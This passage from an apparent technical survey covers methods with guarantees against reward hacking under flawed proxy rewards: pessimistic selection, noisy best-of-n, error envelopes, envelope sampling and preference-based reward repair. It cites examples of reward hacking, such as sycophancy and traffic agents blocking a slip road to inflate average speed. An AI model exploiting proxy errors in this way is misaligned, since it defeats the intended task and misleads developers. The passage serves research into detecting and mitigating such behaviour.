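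The regret is then at most a constant times (√C(π\*) · RMSE + λ · C(π\*) + RMSE²/λ). Setting λ to RMSE/√C(π\*) makes the three terms equal, and this upper bound then matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound that holds for all rules. Once n is large enough, drawing more samples can't raise the upper bound.

In the example, always giving the excellent answer has a coefficient of 100, so λ should be 0.001. The threshold t is then about 0.80, which rules out the usual answer. The rule's target policy gives the excellent answer 98% of the time and the useless one 2%, for a true return of 0.88. Best-of-n peaks at 0.86, and reaching that peak requires knowing which n to use.

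Jain and colleagues instead add random noise to every score before picking the highest. The noise is partly meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With many samples and Gumbel noise of scale s, an answer's probability becomes proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R̃(y)/s), which is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength s. The noise doesn't shrink as n grows, so even with many samples, the answer that scored highest before noise isn't certain to be chosen. If the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution, the regret is at most about s · C(π\*) + RMSE²/s + √C(π\*) · RMSE, plus a term that vanishes with enough samples.

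This result depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors. In the example, the recommended noise scale is again 0.001, and the regret should be at most about 0.3. But the useless answer scores 0.1 higher than the excellent one, which multiplies its odds by e¹⁰⁰ at this noise scale. With enough samples, the rule almost always returns the useless answer, and the regret is 0.9. A noise scale of about 0.05 would give a true return of 0.83, but finding it requires knowing about the error. Jain and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold qualitatively for other error distributions. But Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a KL-penalised policy can miss the best possible guarantee whatever the strength of the penalty. Jain and colleagues' second method avoids the exponential by adding noise to the chi-squared rule instead.

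In practice, pessimism helps most when the reward model is poor. Huang and colleagues tested the small language model Phi-3-Mini on school maths problems with n = 8,192. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. They also reported results for the best λ in each case, which a developer can find only by checking the model's answers against correct ones.

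Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this rule is too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer, including good ones. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lower each new answer's score in proportion to how badly the network predicts its features. On the same school maths benchmark with another small model, best-of-n accuracy without this deduction peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the deduction, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On two other benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score, so much of the benefit there came from avoiding odd answers rather than correcting scores. They prove a guarantee only for a simplified linear model.

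### A limit based on distance

The coverage bound needs the proxy's average error on the base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* replaces this with a function h, called an error envelope, that limits the error at each distance. The assumption is that

|J̃(π) − J(π)| ≤ h(d(π, π₀)),

where d is the average KL divergence from the base policy and h never decreases. If a method can move the model by at most D, the proposition follows immediately: the proxy overestimates the return of any policy the method can reach by at most h(D). It covers training, best-of-n and prompt editing, provided that someone has limited the change in behaviour. A cap on the number of edits to a prompt isn't enough, because one short instruction can change behaviour a great deal.

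No envelope is needed if the proxy's errors all lie in an interval of width M. In that case, moving a distance d changes the overestimate by at most M · √(d/2). For best-of-n, d is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. If we know only that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M is 2, and the bound is already 0.62 for n = 2. From n = 4, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible overestimate.

A larger distance from the base policy also doesn't have to mean a larger error. In the paper's counterexample, the base policy gives three answers equally often and the proxy overrates only the second, so it overestimates the base policy's average reward by 0.33. For a policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time, the distance is 0.28 and the overestimate falls to 0.15. For another that gives the second answer 40% of the time, the distance is only 0.013, but the overestimate rises to 0.40.

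Staying close to the base policy therefore offers little protection against errors on common answers. In an example with five answers, the proxy overrates the most common one by 0.9, and even a method restricted to a narrow family of policies then lowers the true return from 0.31 to 0.04. Unlike an error on the one-in-10,000 answer, though, this error would show up in the first few labelled samples.

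### Choosing which answers to label

If rare errors cause the damage, labelling more of the base policy's typical answers is an inefficient way to find them. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which answers experts should label before developers correct the proxy and train on it. They prove that regret, measured with a KL penalty, is at most half the product of the optimisation strength, a coverage factor and the variance of the corrected proxy's error. Developers can improve the coverage factor through their choice of the distribution of answers to label.

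Their method is envelope sampling, which is unrelated to the error envelope above. It selects answers for labelling, each with a chance proportional to the highest probability that a model trained on any plausible reward could give it. To apply it, the developer first optimises a model for the flawed proxy, then samples from that model with extra weight on its rarer answers.

In their stylised case, the base policy gives 100 different bad answers with a total probability of, say, 0.1%, and the proxy overrates all of them. Each label corrects the proxy's rating of only the labelled answer. Their theorem implies that, with 95% probability, a model trained after 71,000 labels on the base policy's answers still gives bad answers at least 11% of the time, and more often under stronger optimisation. About 1,540 labels chosen by envelope sampling correct the ratings of all the bad answers with the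 same probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), labelling the base model's answers left the reward hacking in place, while envelope sampling reduced it.

The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie within a set distance of the current proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this.

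### Repairing a proxy with preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also looks for errors where optimisation leads, but it asks people only which of two trajectories they prefer. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a hand-written proxy and a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
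2. Ask which is better in pairs of trajectories, one from this policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Fit a correction to the original proxy using all the answers so far.

Many corrections to the proxy would fit the same preferences, so the training loss favours small, targeted ones. One penalty keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. Another discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward on pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the other trajectory's reward. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour. The penalties fade over time in case the proxy has other faults.

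Suppose an agent can choose one of four options. The proxy ranks A first and D second, the reference policy picks C, and D is truly best. One comparison shows C is better than A, so the correction lowers A below D and the agent moves to D. But the agent would also move to D if B were truly best. Comparisons would keep showing that D is better than C, and the agent would never try B.

A variant with extra exploration avoids getting stuck. It keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal, and compares the trained policy with the reference policy only if doing so is nearly as informative as the best available comparison. Otherwise it compares the two policies in the set whose difference is most uncertain. Theorem 4.1 bounds the total true return that the compared policies lose over T rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly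 halves the bound on the average loss per round.

The proof bounds each round's regret by the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two policies. Every comparison reduces that uncertainty, and the sum of the squared uncertainties grows only logarithmically with T. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum of the uncertainties gives the bound its √T factor. The theorem assumes that a trajectory's return is a linear function of known features and that people's choices follow a standard model, in which they are more likely to choose the better trajectory when the difference in return is larger. The bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible return. A companion theorem covers unknown dynamics.

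This bound matches the one for an earlier preference-learning method up to constants. It has no term for the quality of the starting proxy, so it doesn't explain why repairing a proxy should take fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

In the version without extra exploration, if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least the reference policy's (Theorem 4.3). The repaired proxy is not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues, who count optimisation as hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true return than the reference policy (Corollary 4.5).

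The theorem assumes that people compare trajectories by how much value each action gave up relative to the best available action, and that they make no errors. It also assumes that they compare every trajectory of the trained policy with every trajectory of the reference policy, and that the repaired reward agrees with all their answers. The trained policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its trajectories give up no value and can't lose a comparison. Because the repaired reward agrees with people's answers, these trajectories can't lose under the true reward either. Averaging over trajectories gives the result. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing, or that it ends up much better than the reference.

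The tests used four environments: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed, and the trained vehicles blocked a slip road so that others couldn't join. PBRR matched or beat every alternative within the preference budgets, and in every environment except traffic it significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round. It also worked with a random reference policy. In the grid world, the reward function learned from scratch still rewarded standing on tomato squares after 1,800 comparisons, so the agent stayed on one tomato. In the insulin task, training on the repaired proxy for longer than during the repair process eventually lowered the true return.

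Neither theorem strictly covers these tests. The tested version has no extra exploration, so Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply. The preferences came from a noisy simulation based on total return, whereas Theorem 4.3 assumes error-free comparisons based on the value given up.

### What can be checked without the true reward

Each result combines quantities that developers can measure with others that depend on the true reward.

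| Result | Measurable without the true reward | Requires the true reward or an assumption about it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage bound | Coverage of the trained policy | RMSE |
| Best-of-n | n | RMSE, coverage of a good policy |
| Pessimistic choice | Largest multiplier on any answer | RMSE and coverage, to set λ |
| Error envelope | Distance moved | The envelope |
| Known error range | Distance moved | The range, unless both rewards have known limits |
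| Envelope sampling | Probabilities under the trained model | Expert labels, closeness of the true reward |
| Repair, Theorem 4.1 | Number of rounds | Linear returns, how people choose |
| Repair, Theorem 4.3 | Whether the policy has stopped changing | Error-free comparisons |

Only the bound from a known error range can be fully checked, and it is usually too loose to help. Even the measurable quantities can be hard to estimate. A few very rare answers can dominate the coverage coefficient, and a sample may miss them. Tang and colleagues add that the RMSE typically can't be computed from preference labels, which show which answer is better but not how good either one is.

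A modest number of expert scores still gives a useful guarantee for weak optimisation. If experts score 3,000 random answers from the base policy and find no errors in the proxy's scores, then with about 95% confidence the proxy is wrong on at most 0.1% of the base policy's answers. Best-of-10 therefore returns a wrongly scored answer at most 1% of the time. For best-of-1,000, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 100%.
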